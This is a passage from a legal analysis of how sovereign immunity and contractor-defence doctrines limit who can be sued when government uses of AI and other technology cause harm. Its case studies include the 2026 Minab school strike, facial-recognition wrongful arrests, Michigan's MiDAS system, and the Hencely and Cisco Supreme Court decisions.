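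An agency that buys a risk-scoring system decides how many false alarms to tolerate and how many staff should check the results. Those decisions trade accuracy against money and speed, so the discretionary function exception would probably protect them even if they were foolish. It would not cover an employee's failure to do a check that the agency's manual required. A reviewer who is supposed to examine each result but clicks "approve" without reading is a harder case. In Coulthurst v. United States (2000), a prisoner sued after the cable of a prison weight machine snapped, and a federal appeals court held that the exception would not cover an inspector who had merely been lazy or inattentive. A court that followed Coulthurst would probably let a claim over the reviewer's inattention go ahead.

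Under the first step, precise safety rules make an agency easier to sue, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer loose guidance. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. A claimant could cite a skipped test as a breach of mandatory policy. But the memorandum lets agencies waive the requirements, and it does not apply to national security systems.

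### What Martin v. United States changed

In October 2017 an FBI team broke down the door of a house near Atlanta, set off a flash-bang grenade and pointed guns at Curtrina Martin and her partner while her seven-year-old son was at home. The agents were looking for a suspected gang member who lived nearby. Their leader had relied on his personal GPS device, and nobody noticed the house number on the mailbox. The FBI used no AI, but agents who trust an AI tool's wrong answer could make a similar mistake.

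The FTCA normally keeps the government immune from claims for assault and false arrest. In 1974, after federal drug agents raided the wrong homes in Collinsville, Illinois, Congress restored liability for such torts by federal law enforcement officers. The appeals court in Martin read that amendment as overriding the discretionary function exception too. It still rejected the family's claims for intentional torts, because it thought the Constitution's Supremacy Clause protected officers whose acts had some connection with federal policy.

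In June 2025 a unanimous Supreme Court rejected both readings. It held that the amendment overrides only the exception for intentional torts, and that the Supremacy Clause gives the United States no defence in an FTCA suit. The Court sent the family's case back to the appeals court to reconsider whether the discretionary function exception bars it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor suggested in a separate opinion that the exception may well not cover a raid on the wrong house. If so, the United States could owe damages when agents break into a home because software gave them the wrong address. But if the exception does cover such raids, an agent's choice of how to check an address counts as a policy judgment, and a choice about how far to trust a facial recognition match might too.

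### War, soldiers and secrets

Congress also kept immunity for claims that arise from the armed forces' combatant activities in time of war. Courts have read "combatant activities" to include more than fighting. In Johnson v. United States (1948), the Ninth Circuit remarked in passing that the term would cover supplying ammunition to ships in a combat area, but it held that the exception did not protect the Navy's post-war activities in that case. In Koohi v. United States (1992), which concerned Iran Air flight 655, the same court applied the exception to undeclared hostilities.

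Another exception covers any claim arising in a foreign country. Some lower courts used to allow these claims if the injury resulted from careless planning at an office in the United States. The Supreme Court ended that practice in Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain (2004), a suit by a Mexican doctor over his abduction, which American drug agents had arranged. A claim for an injury that happened abroad now fails even if officials made the careless decision in the United States. This matters for military AI because an analyst in Virginia can maintain the data used for a strike abroad.

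A separate rule, from Feres v. United States (1950), bars service members from suing the government for injuries that arise from their service. The Court inferred this rule rather than finding it in the Act, partly because Congress had already given service members a benefits scheme. If an Army autonomous truck runs over a soldier on a training exercise in Texas, the soldier can claim disability benefits but cannot sue the United States for damages.

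Judges may also refuse to hear a case under the political question doctrine, which leaves some decisions to the president and Congress. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that US officials had linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners denied any link and sued. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed their remaining claims because hearing them would have required it to review the president's choice of target.

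The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised it in United States v. Reynolds (1953), after three civilians died in the crash of a bomber carrying secret equipment. Their widows asked for the accident report, and the Court let the Air Force withhold it. The report, declassified decades later, described maintenance failures and contained very little about the equipment. In a case about AI targeting, the privilege could cover the target database, the software's recommendation and the record of who approved it, which would leave a claimant little else to prove negligence with.

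### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Asser Institute, 2026) reports that about 260 pupils were there that Saturday morning, and cites an analysis by the investigative group Bellingcat that identified the missile as an American Tomahawk. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168, and some early estimates reached 175.

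The United States has never formally accepted responsibility. In March, an American official said a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). President Trump later said the strike was still under investigation and was not done "on purpose" (Amnesty International USA). A White House spokesperson had promised that the Pentagon would publish a full report, but it had released no findings by July (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026) or by late November (O'Connor).

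In September, experts working for the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. They concluded that the strike was aimed at the school building, not at the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. Their report is not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected it (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

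An old record is the most likely explanation for the choice of target. The building had once belonged to the military base, but by 2016 the Iranians had walled it off and turned it into a school. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note about them. According to The Decoder, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, nobody choosing targets saw the note because the relevant computer systems were not connected. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs.

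American commanders used AI in the campaign. The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone footage and intercepted signals, and helps officers pick targets and weapons. Anthropic's Claude model was part of the system and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, The Decoder reports. It is disputed whether the school was among them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a preliminary finding that the school had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but it also calls AI's role unclear and quotes officials who blamed "human error in wartime". Investigators examined AI tools as a possible cause, but officials thought new technology was unlikely to be responsible, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Those officials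 had an interest in defending a system they were still using, although blaming their own staff also reflected badly on them.

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that AI systems turn stale intelligence into targets faster and leave people less time to check it, so they think it is a mistake to ask only whether AI misidentified the school. Their argument is plausible for a campaign that struck more than 1,000 targets in a day, but it depends on how the campaign worked in general, and the public still doesn't know how officers approved this strike. Marta Bo of the Asser Institute, however, notes that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt users to fetch newer images, so a properly configured system might have saved the school.

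The dispute over AI does not matter much for a negligence claim, because in both accounts somebody was careless, either in failing to update the record or in failing to check what the software proposed. Woodcock and Dorsey also cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, and that files went years without review. If that rule was mandatory and covered the school's file, breaking it could defeat the discretionary function exception at the first step of the Berkovitz test. On the facts alone, the families may have a better negligence case than some of the people suing OpenAI.

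### Who could sue over Minab?

| Claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Families against the United States, in an American court | FTCA exceptions for foreign injuries and combat |
| Families against individual officers or analysts | The United States replaces them as defendant, and the same exceptions apply |
| Families against the United States, in another country's courts | Immunity of states from foreign courts |
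| Iran against the United States, in an international court | The United States would have to consent |
| Families against Palantir or Anthropic | The companies' own defences |

An American court would probably dismiss a suit against the United States under the foreign-country exception, because it could apply that exception without seeing any classified documents. After Sosa, the families couldn't avoid the exception by showing that the mistake happened at a desk in Washington. The combatant activities exception would also bar the claim. Even without these exceptions, the families would have to distinguish their case from that of the Sudanese factory owners.

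Suing the federal employees responsible does not avoid the government's immunity, because the Westfall Act of 1988 makes the United States the defendant when an employee is sued for a tort committed at work. The Supreme Court held in United States v. Smith (1991), a case about an army doctor in Italy, that this applies even when the foreign-country exception then prevents the victim from recovering anything. The families are also unlikely to win damages under the Constitution. In Hernández v. Mesa (2020), the Court refused to allow such a claim by the parents of a Mexican teenager whom an American border agent had shot from across the border.

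Some families have gone to court in Iran. The state broadcaster's *‘They never came home’* (2026) describes the first civil hearing, in Tehran. Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) reports that the Iranian government has also sent evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries. According to a Serbian report, *Iran pokrenuo pravne postupke u SAD i četiri evropske zemlje zbog napada* (2026), Iran's vice-president for legal affairs, Majid Ansari, said some of those cases had begun and officials were still registering others. These accounts come from the Iranian government. A Tehran court can award damages but has no obvious way to collect them. European courts would probably dismiss suits against the United States itself, because the International Court of Justice held in 2012 that states keep their immunity in foreign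 courts for what their armed forces do in an armed conflict, even if the claim is about war crimes.

International law requires a government that violates the laws of war to make full reparation, as Human Rights Watch (2026) points out. The UN experts also called for full compensation, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). But states owe this duty to each other, so a bereaved parent cannot enforce it in an American court. The law professor Crootof (2026) adds in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that if the strike was an accident and broke no rule of international law, the United States owes no reparation even in theory.

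The outcome depends heavily on where the missile landed and whom it killed. The Feres doctrine would have barred the families' claims if it had hit American troops. If the same stale record had caused a missile to hit a school in Texas during an exercise, the families could have brought an FTCA claim and used the revalidation rule to overcome the discretionary function exception.

Because plaintiffs cannot sue the government, Palantir and Anthropic are the obvious remaining defendants with money. Sovereign immunity alone could therefore make military work riskier for suppliers. Whether suppliers can also invoke the FTCA's exceptions is a separate legal question.

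Immunity also leaves safety up to the customer's own policy. Crootof writes that the Pentagon published a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm and hired about 166 people to carry it out, but scrapped the policies and eliminated the jobs under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for harm-prevention features in AI tools, "so they don't get them". This is what the deterrence model predicts when a supplier expects to pay for little of the harm. But it doesn't prove that liability would have changed Maven's design, because a military that wanted such features could have ordered them.

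### Payments without liability

The United States sometimes pays foreign victims without admitting that it owes them anything. The Foreign Claims Act covers non-combat accidents, such as an army truck hitting a farmer's cow, but excludes harm from combat. Commanders can instead offer combat victims ex gratia payments, which the law treats as gifts. A 2019 statute capped these payments at $3 million a year.

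The payments are small. After an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing at least 42 people, the military paid about $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury. At that rate, payments for 156 deaths in Minab would total $936,000. The Minab families could not demand payment, or appeal if the Pentagon refused it. The 2019 statute also requires a commander to find that the recipient is friendly to the United States, a finding that seems unlikely in Iran during the war. Families of the people killed on Iran Air flight 655 received money through a settlement between the United States and Iran.

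### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

People injured by local police have better prospects. Section 1983, a civil rights law from 1871, lets them sue state and local officers for violating their federal rights. The officers can claim qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that such conduct was unlawful. If a judge denies that immunity on a point of law, the officers can usually appeal immediately, an advantage that neither OpenAI nor a government contractor has. A city has no qualified immunity, but it is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A state itself can't be sued under section 1983.

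Facial recognition software compares a photograph with a database and returns the most similar faces. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches. Software had linked an old driving licence photograph of him to blurry security footage. Detectives then showed a line-up that included his picture to a security contractor who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. He sued the city, its police chief and a detective, but not the company that made the software.

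Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000, which is 50 times what the American military paid for a death in the Kunduz hospital. The city also agreed not to arrest people based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a line-up that directly follows one, and to review earlier cases in which police had used the technology. The city bore the whole cost of the settlement, rather than sharing it with the technology's supplier.

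Other claimants may do worse, because an arrest is lawful if the officer had probable cause, even if it was the wrong person. In Baker v. McCollan (1979), a man spent several days in jail because his brother had used his name, and the Supreme Court held that the sheriff's failure to discover the mistake sooner had not violated the Constitution. If the software matches a suspect and a witness then picks that person out of a line-up, the officer can argue that any reasonable officer would have made the arrest. But the two pieces of evidence aren't independent, because the software selects people who look like the culprit, which makes a witness more likely than usual to pick an innocent person from the line-up.

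### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. MiDAS followed programmed rules, and machine learning had little to do with its errors. One rule spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so somebody who had worked in January and lost the job in February could appear to have hidden wages in March. The agency sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer checked, and treated people who didn't reply as guilty. It then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. The state later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong.

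Michigan's immunity statute barred an ordinary tort claim against the agency, so the claimants argued that the state had taken their property without due process, in breach of Michigan's constitution. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages on that basis, and the state settled for $20 million. The first claimants had sued in 2015, and most of the seven years before the ruling were spent arguing over whether they could sue.

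Other claimants sued agency staff in federal court, together with the companies behind the system, including Fast Enterprises, SAS Institute and CSG Government Solutions. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to give the staff qualified immunity at that stage of the case, because the right to notice and a hearing before the state takes a person's property was well established even though the technology was new. That reasoning would help people whom a newer AI system wrongly cuts off from benefits. It is less useful to someone like Williams, because officials are not liable for many honest mistakes under the law on probable cause. The state alone paid the $20 million settlement, because the suit that led to it was against the agency and not the suppliers.

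### Britain and Germany

In Britain, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the government for its employees' torts much as they would sue a private employer. Judges have added combat immunity, under which the armed forces owe no duty of care during actual fighting. The UK Supreme Court kept that rule narrow in Smith v Ministry of Defence (2013). Some of the claims came from soldiers and bereaved relatives after one British tank fired on another in Iraq in 2003. They blamed the ministry for poor training and for failing to provide equipment for telling friend from foe. A majority let the claims go ahead because officials had made those decisions far from the battlefield. Feres would have barred the same claims in the United States. A British soldier injured because an AI targeting system misidentified them could therefore sue over the decision to buy the system or the failure to test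 it. Foreign civilians have less recourse, because the UK Supreme Court held in 2017 that they cannot sue in tort over some acts of government policy in military operations abroad.

German courts faced a case closer to Minab. In September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized. The bombs killed about a hundred people, many of them civilians who had come to collect fuel. Germany made voluntary payments of $5,000 to each victim's family, and some relatives sued for more. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice held that Germany's law on official liability does not apply to combat operations abroad. It also found that the colonel had not breached his duty, because he had used the information available to him and could not have known that civilians were there. The Federal Constitutional Court let the result stand in 2020, but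 only on the second ground, and expressed doubt about the first. A future claimant who could prove that a German officer had ignored a warning in the target file might therefore get a hearing on the facts.

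## When does working for a government protect a company from suit?

When sovereign immunity blocks a suit against the government, the injured person often sues its supplier instead. The supplier has no automatic protection, because the FTCA's exceptions cover only claims against the United States. State tort law therefore applies to a defence contractor unless federal law preempts (displaces) it. Since 1940 federal judges have developed several rules that protect contractors, mostly without a statute to guide them. In April 2026 the Supreme Court cut back the broadest of those rules. Two months later it took away the main federal claim open to foreign victims of human rights abuses.

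### Builders that do what the government orders

Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co. (1940) arose after the federal government hired a company to build dikes in the Missouri River to improve navigation. The dikes turned the current against the Nebraska bank, and the company's paddle steamers sped up the erosion. The river washed away about 95 acres of the Yearsley family's land. The family sued the company, although they accepted that the government had authorised and directed its work.

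The Supreme Court held that the company owed them nothing. A contractor that carries out the government's instructions is liable only if it exceeds them, or if the government had no lawful power to give them. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that if the erosion amounted to taking private property for public use, the Constitution required the government to pay, and the family could sue it for the money in a special federal court. The Supreme Court did not decide whether there had been a taking. The appeals court had thought there was none, which would leave the family with no claim against anyone.

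The Yearsley defense is easiest to use for a company that follows detailed orders. It is harder to use when the contract sets a goal and lets the company choose the method, because the company has trouble showing that the government ordered the action that hurt someone.

### Designs that the government approves

The government contractor defence comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle was co-piloting a Marine helicopter when it crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise in April 1983. He survived the impact but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut, and that equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded the father $725,000.

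The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that a supplier in Sikorsky's position could have a defence, even though Congress had never enacted one. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that liability would affect the government's interest in buying equipment, because a supplier that juries could hold liable for a design the government had chosen would either refuse to build it or charge more. He also required a real conflict between state law and federal policy. He found one by analogy with the discretionary function exception, through which Congress had protected the government from damages over policy choices. Choosing a military design is often such a choice, because it means trading safety against combat effectiveness. If the manufacturer had to pay damages over that choice, the government would end up paying them through higher prices.

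The same reasoning limits the defence. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling power, the manufacturer can satisfy both the contract and a state's safety rules, so the two don't conflict. If an officer orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open. Some lower courts had based the defence on the Feres doctrine, but Scalia refused to, partly because that would have protected the maker of any off-the-shelf product that injured a soldier.

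Under the resulting test, a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. federal officials approved reasonably precise specifications for it;
2. the supplier built it as specified; and
3. the supplier told the government about any dangers that only the supplier knew of.

The first two conditions ensure that an official, not just the company, considered the feature. Without the third, a company would have a reason to hide a danger, since it might lose the contract by disclosing it. But the company only has to disclose dangers it knows about, so a manufacturer that never tested its hatch under water would have nothing to report. The Court also rejected a stricter test from another appeals court, under which a contractor that had played a real part in the design would have had to tell the government about safer alternatives, because Scalia did not want to discourage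 contractors from helping with design.

The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back and asked the appeals court to explain whether it thought any reasonable jury could have rejected the defence on the evidence, so Boyle's father had not necessarily lost.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting, accused the majority of creating a protection for contractors that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact. He also thought the defence was far too broad because it covered any made-to-order product, from a space shuttle to a mail van, and any victim, including a child on the beach where a helicopter came down. It didn't require an official to have accepted a danger in return for some benefit, so it still applied if the company made a mistake and the official who approved the drawings missed it. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in a separate dissent that Congress was better equipped than judges to balance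 the interests involved.

Brennan's point about blunders is hard to answer, because the majority justified the defence by officials' policy choices, and an official who hasn't noticed a flaw hasn't made a policy choice about it.

Scalia expected suppliers to pass the cost of liability on to the government "substantially if not totally", which would weaken the steering claim. Suppose a contractor expects to pay $4 million in damages over the life of a contract. If it can add $4 million to its price, it earns the same profit with or without the defence, so the defence gives it no reason to prefer military customers, and the government gets the saving. The defence can influence the contractor's choice of customer only to the extent that the contractor can't raise its price, perhaps because it has already signed a fixed-price contract or because no insurer will quote for the risk. Scalia's claim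 was a prediction, and he offered no data on how much of the cost contractors pass on.

Courts have enforced the requirement of precise specifications. After Hurricane Katrina, people whose property had flooded in New Orleans sued Washington Group International, a contractor to the Army Corps of Engineers, alleging that its careless work had contributed to the flooding. In 2010 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to let the company use the defence because the specifications for that work had not been reasonably precise. A supplier therefore has good reason to ask for detailed specifications and a signed approval. The agency has little reason to refuse, because the discretionary function exception protects decisions such as its choice of specifications. If both the supplier and the agency are protected, the victim may have nobody to sue.

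### Battlefield preemption

Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan mostly sold services, such as interpreting, catering and guarding, and no official had approved a specification for each thing their employees did. In Saleh v. Titan Corp. (2009), former detainees at Abu Ghraib prison near Baghdad, and relatives of some who had died, sued two companies over torture and other abuse. Titan had supplied interpreters to the American military at the prison, and CACI had supplied interrogators.

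The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the claims by two votes to one. Judge Laurence Silberman used the method of Boyle but applied the exception for combatant activities instead of the discretionary function exception. He read the combatant activities exception as a decision by Congress to keep tort law off the battlefield. Under his test, a claim failed if it arose from the company's part in combatant activities, the company was integrated into those activities, and the military kept command authority over them. The test did not depend on what the government had told the company to do.

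Judge Merrick Garland dissented. In his view, Boyle protected contractors from contradictory duties, and a contractor that broke federal policy had faced no contradiction.

Other courts adopted versions of Silberman's test. In 2014 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, the Carolinas and two neighbouring states, adopted one in suits by service members who blamed their illnesses partly on waste that the contractor KBR had burned in open pits. The Second Circuit, in New York, set a stricter test for contractors in 2021, holding that federal law displaced state law only if the claim challenged something that could reasonably count as the military's own conduct or decision.

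Under the Saleh test, a contractor that broke the army's rules got the same protection as one that followed them. The army could still withhold payment or cancel the contract, but a contractor no longer had to worry much about being sued by the people it injured.

### The Bagram bombing

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, decided on 22 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach by six votes to three. The case arose from a bombing on Veterans Day in 2016 at Bagram Airfield, then the largest American base in Afghanistan. Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, was walking toward a five-kilometre race when Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him. Nayeb detonated a suicide vest, and the explosion killed five people and wounded 17. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries that left him permanently disabled. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented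 a far worse attack.

Nayeb worked in the base's vehicle yard for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided logistics at Bagram. The military knew about his past involvement with the Taliban but cleared him anyway under its "Afghan First" policy, which required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. Fluor was responsible for supervising him, and the base's rules required it to escort people with his type of badge everywhere except their work sites and keep them in constant view. When his shift ended, Fluor relied instead on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee, and nobody noticed for nearly an hour that Nayeb hadn't left. He had built the bomb on the base with tools he borrowed from work and did not need for his job. Fluor had also failed to discipline him adequately for sleeping on duty and disappearing from his work area. The Army's investigators named Fluor's complacency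 and lack of supervision as the primary cause.

Because Hencely couldn't sue the government, he sued Fluor for negligence under the law of South Carolina, where two of its subsidiaries are based. The lower courts ruled for Fluor under the battlefield rule, even though Fluor had allegedly disobeyed the military.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that state law must yield only to the Constitution or a valid federal statute or treaty, and that none of them expressly barred this suit. The combatant activities exception protects the government, not its contractors. Boyle did not help Fluor either, because it covers a contractor only when the government directed it to do what the victim complains about. Nobody had directed Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised, and Fluor could have satisfied both the Army and South Carolina law by watching him. The suit could go ahead because the government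 had "neither ordered nor authorized" the conduct at issue. Thomas quoted Garland's dissent repeatedly and agreed that this kind of contract resembled the air conditioner in Boyle rather than the helicopter.

Thomas also restated the limits of Boyle, writing that there would generally be no preemption when the government had bought a stock model or when its specifications did not address the alleged defect. Scalia had offered both situations as examples, and Thomas treated them as general limits on the defence. A company that sells an army the same product it sells to everybody else therefore gets little protection from Boyle. This weakens the steering claim for general-purpose products, which may include many AI models, and leaves it stronger for equipment that a government designs or specifies in detail.

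Thomas did not think the result should surprise contractors. Congress had expressly protected some of them, including those that carried out atomic weapons tests, and could have done the same for Fluor. In 2008 the Defense Department had told contractors not to expect the sovereignty of the United States to shield them from responsibility for their own actions.

### Alito's dissent and what remains open

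Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had voted with Silberman in Saleh as an appeals judge. Alito argued that the Constitution gives the federal government alone the power to wage war, so state tort law cannot apply to a claim closely tied to decisions about how to fight one. Thomas replied by citing old cases in which courts had awarded damages for wartime acts, including an 1804 case against a naval captain who had seized a Danish ship on unlawful orders. Alito answered that judges had decided those cases under federal common law, not state law. Thomas thought this made no difference, because if the Constitution ruled out wartime tort suits, it would have ruled out those suits too.

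Alito's practical objections are more persuasive. Fluor had said it would blame the military at trial, so a jury might have to judge whether Afghan First was wise. Fluor could demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. South Carolina normally applies the law of the place where an injury happened, so the court might have to use Afghan law as it stood in 2016. Thomas responded that American courts have long decided cases under foreign law, and that both sides here had relied on South Carolina law.

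One of Alito's observations counts against the steering claim. Under South Carolina law, a victim can sometimes collect full compensation from any one of the parties at fault. If a jury blamed Fluor for 60% of a $10 million loss and the Army for 40%, Fluor might have to pay all $10 million because the Army is immune. In a civilian accident, Fluor could normally seek a contribution from whoever else was responsible, so sovereign immunity can increase what a contractor pays.

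Hencely had unusually strong evidence because the Army had investigated, blamed the contractor and explained why in a report he could use in court. Most claimants won't have such a report, and without one it may be difficult to prove that the military did not authorise what the contractor did. The Minab families, for example, still have no published findings. Thomas assumed, as the lower court had, that Fluor departed from its instructions, and sent the case back without deciding whether Fluor was liable.

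Yearsley and Boyle still protect contractors that followed the government's instructions. A court may also dismiss a case under the political question doctrine, as the Fourth Circuit did with the burn-pit suits in 2018. The same court found that the doctrine did not bar Hencely's suit.

Congress could still change the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone* (2026) lists options ranging from a statute that reverses Hencely to one that stops contractors from relying on the combatant activities exception at all. It also notes that the decision displaced the tests used by the appeals courts in Washington and Philadelphia, so for now the decision applies nationwide.

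### Waiting longer for an appeal

The Supreme Court's decision in GEO Group v. Menocal in February 2026, two months before Hencely, made Yearsley less useful to contractors. The trial judge had refused to apply Yearsley because GEO had developed its work rules for detainees itself and its contract with the immigration agency did not require them. GEO wanted to appeal that ruling before trial.

All nine justices agreed that GEO had to wait until after trial to appeal the rejection of its Yearsley defense. In the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Kagan reasoned that a contractor relying on Yearsley is arguing that it acted lawfully, and an appeals court can correct a mistake on that question afterward. The detainees had sued in 2014, and their case still had not gone to trial when the Court ruled more than 11 years later.

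The federal government supported the detainees on this point, although it supported Fluor in Hencely. Justice Alito, who agreed with the result in Menocal, acknowledged that lawsuits might make contractors timid or distract them from government work, but did not think the danger serious enough to justify early appeals.

Sacilotto, Walsh and Obermeier (2026), in *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation*, tell contractors that the decision changes how they should budget for and price the risk of federal work. They also think its reasoning could extend to the defence in Boyle. Boyle supports that reading, because Scalia said a jury should decide whether a supplier had met the three conditions, which would make little sense if the supplier had a right to avoid trial. If so, even a contractor with a good defence may have to pay for years of litigation. The steering claim depends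 on companies pricing these differences, and their lawyers are telling them to, though this doesn't show that companies follow the advice.

### Foreign victims lose their main federal claim

The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over torts committed "in violation of the law of nations". Hardly anyone used it until 1980, when lower courts began letting victims sue under it over torture and other abuses abroad. The Supreme Court left room for a narrow set of such claims in Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain, the 2004 case in which it also barred FTCA suits over injuries suffered abroad, even if they were planned in the United States.

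The U.S. Supreme Court closed that opening on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. The plaintiffs practise Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese authorities have suppressed since 1999. They alleged that Cisco, an American technology company, helped build a surveillance system, Golden Shield, to find Falun Gong members, whom officials then detained and tortured. According to the complaint, engineers in the United States designed tools that recognised believers by their patterns of internet use. Cisco allegedly added video surveillance later, which the authorities combined with facial recognition. No court has tested these allegations, and the justices had to assume they were true.

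The Supreme Court was asked whether a company could be liable under the Alien Tort Statute for aiding and abetting a foreign government's violations of international law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion for a 6–3 majority went further and held that courts may not create any new claims under the statute. Victims therefore cannot use it to sue over torture, or to sue a company for aiding torture. Barrett left room only for claims over three wrongs that lawyers recognised in the 18th century: piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. She argued that creating a right to sue is a job for Congress, and that these suits nearly always threaten to disrupt foreign policy.

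One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. Eight justices agreed that this statute does not cover people who assist a torturer. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented on both points and accused the majority of overruling Sosa without admitting it.

Cisco did not have to show that it had followed orders or that an official had approved its specifications, because the court ruled that the claim against it doesn't exist in law. The ruling applies whoever the customer is, but in practice it mainly helps companies that supply governments, because governments carry out most torture and arbitrary detention. It may also save companies substantial sums. Barrett noted that few plaintiffs had won a final judgment under the statute, but that many had obtained large settlements.

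Because of the decision, three other claimants soon lost a verdict they had won against CACI. Suhail Al Shimari, Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e and Salah Al-Ejaili had sued the company over their treatment at Abu Ghraib. *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2026) reports that in 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiring to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment, and awarded each man $14 million, for a total of $42 million. The Fourth Circuit had upheld the verdict in March 2026 and called the defendants "modern-day pirates".

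After Cisco, the plaintiffs tried to turn that phrase into a legal argument, because piracy was one of the three wrongs still on the list. They said CACI, like pirates, had committed cruelty for profit, without a government's authority and outside any foreign state's jurisdiction. On 28 August, in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026), the same Fourth Circuit panel rejected the argument, reversed the judgment and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum added that piracy means robbery at sea and had nothing to do with a prison in Iraq.

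The plaintiffs lost after 18 years of litigation because their only remaining claims against CACI were under the Alien Tort Statute. The judges did not find that the jury had misjudged CACI's conduct, or that the company deserved protection because it worked for the army. CACI had asked the court to make the United States reimburse it for any damages, but that request lapsed when the judges overturned the verdict.

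Saleh had kept Abu Ghraib detainees from using state tort law, and Hencely removes that obstacle. Thomas's reasoning does not depend on the victim's nationality. But the change probably came too late for people injured in Iraq in 2003, because tort claims usually must be filed within a few years. Future foreign claimants would still have to find an American court with jurisdiction over the company, and they might have to prove their case under the law of the country where they were hurt.

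### Suppliers to foreign governments and local police

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells spyware called Pegasus to governments, which use it to take over people's phones. In 2019 the messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO in California for using WhatsApp's servers to send the spyware to about 1,400 devices. NSO argued that it had acted for foreign states and so shared their immunity.

In 2021 the Ninth Circuit rejected NSO's argument, made in a suit brought by WhatsApp, that working for foreign governments gave it their immunity. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 sets out which bodies share a foreign state's immunity, and a private company that merely works for the state is not one of them. The Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in 2023. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable for hacking and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service, and in May 2025 a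 jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. That October Hamilton cut the punitive award to about $4 million because it was out of proportion to the loss, and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed, arguing that the order threatened its survival.

If NSO is right about that, the order matters far more than the damages. It also shows that an American court can disrupt a company's sales to governments without having any power over those governments.

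Unlike most people under surveillance, WhatsApp had American servers, a contract that NSO had broken and the money for years of litigation. The widow of Jamal Khashoggi, the murdered Saudi journalist, sued NSO in Virginia over spyware that she said had infected her phones. The courts dismissed her suit because they had no jurisdiction over the company.

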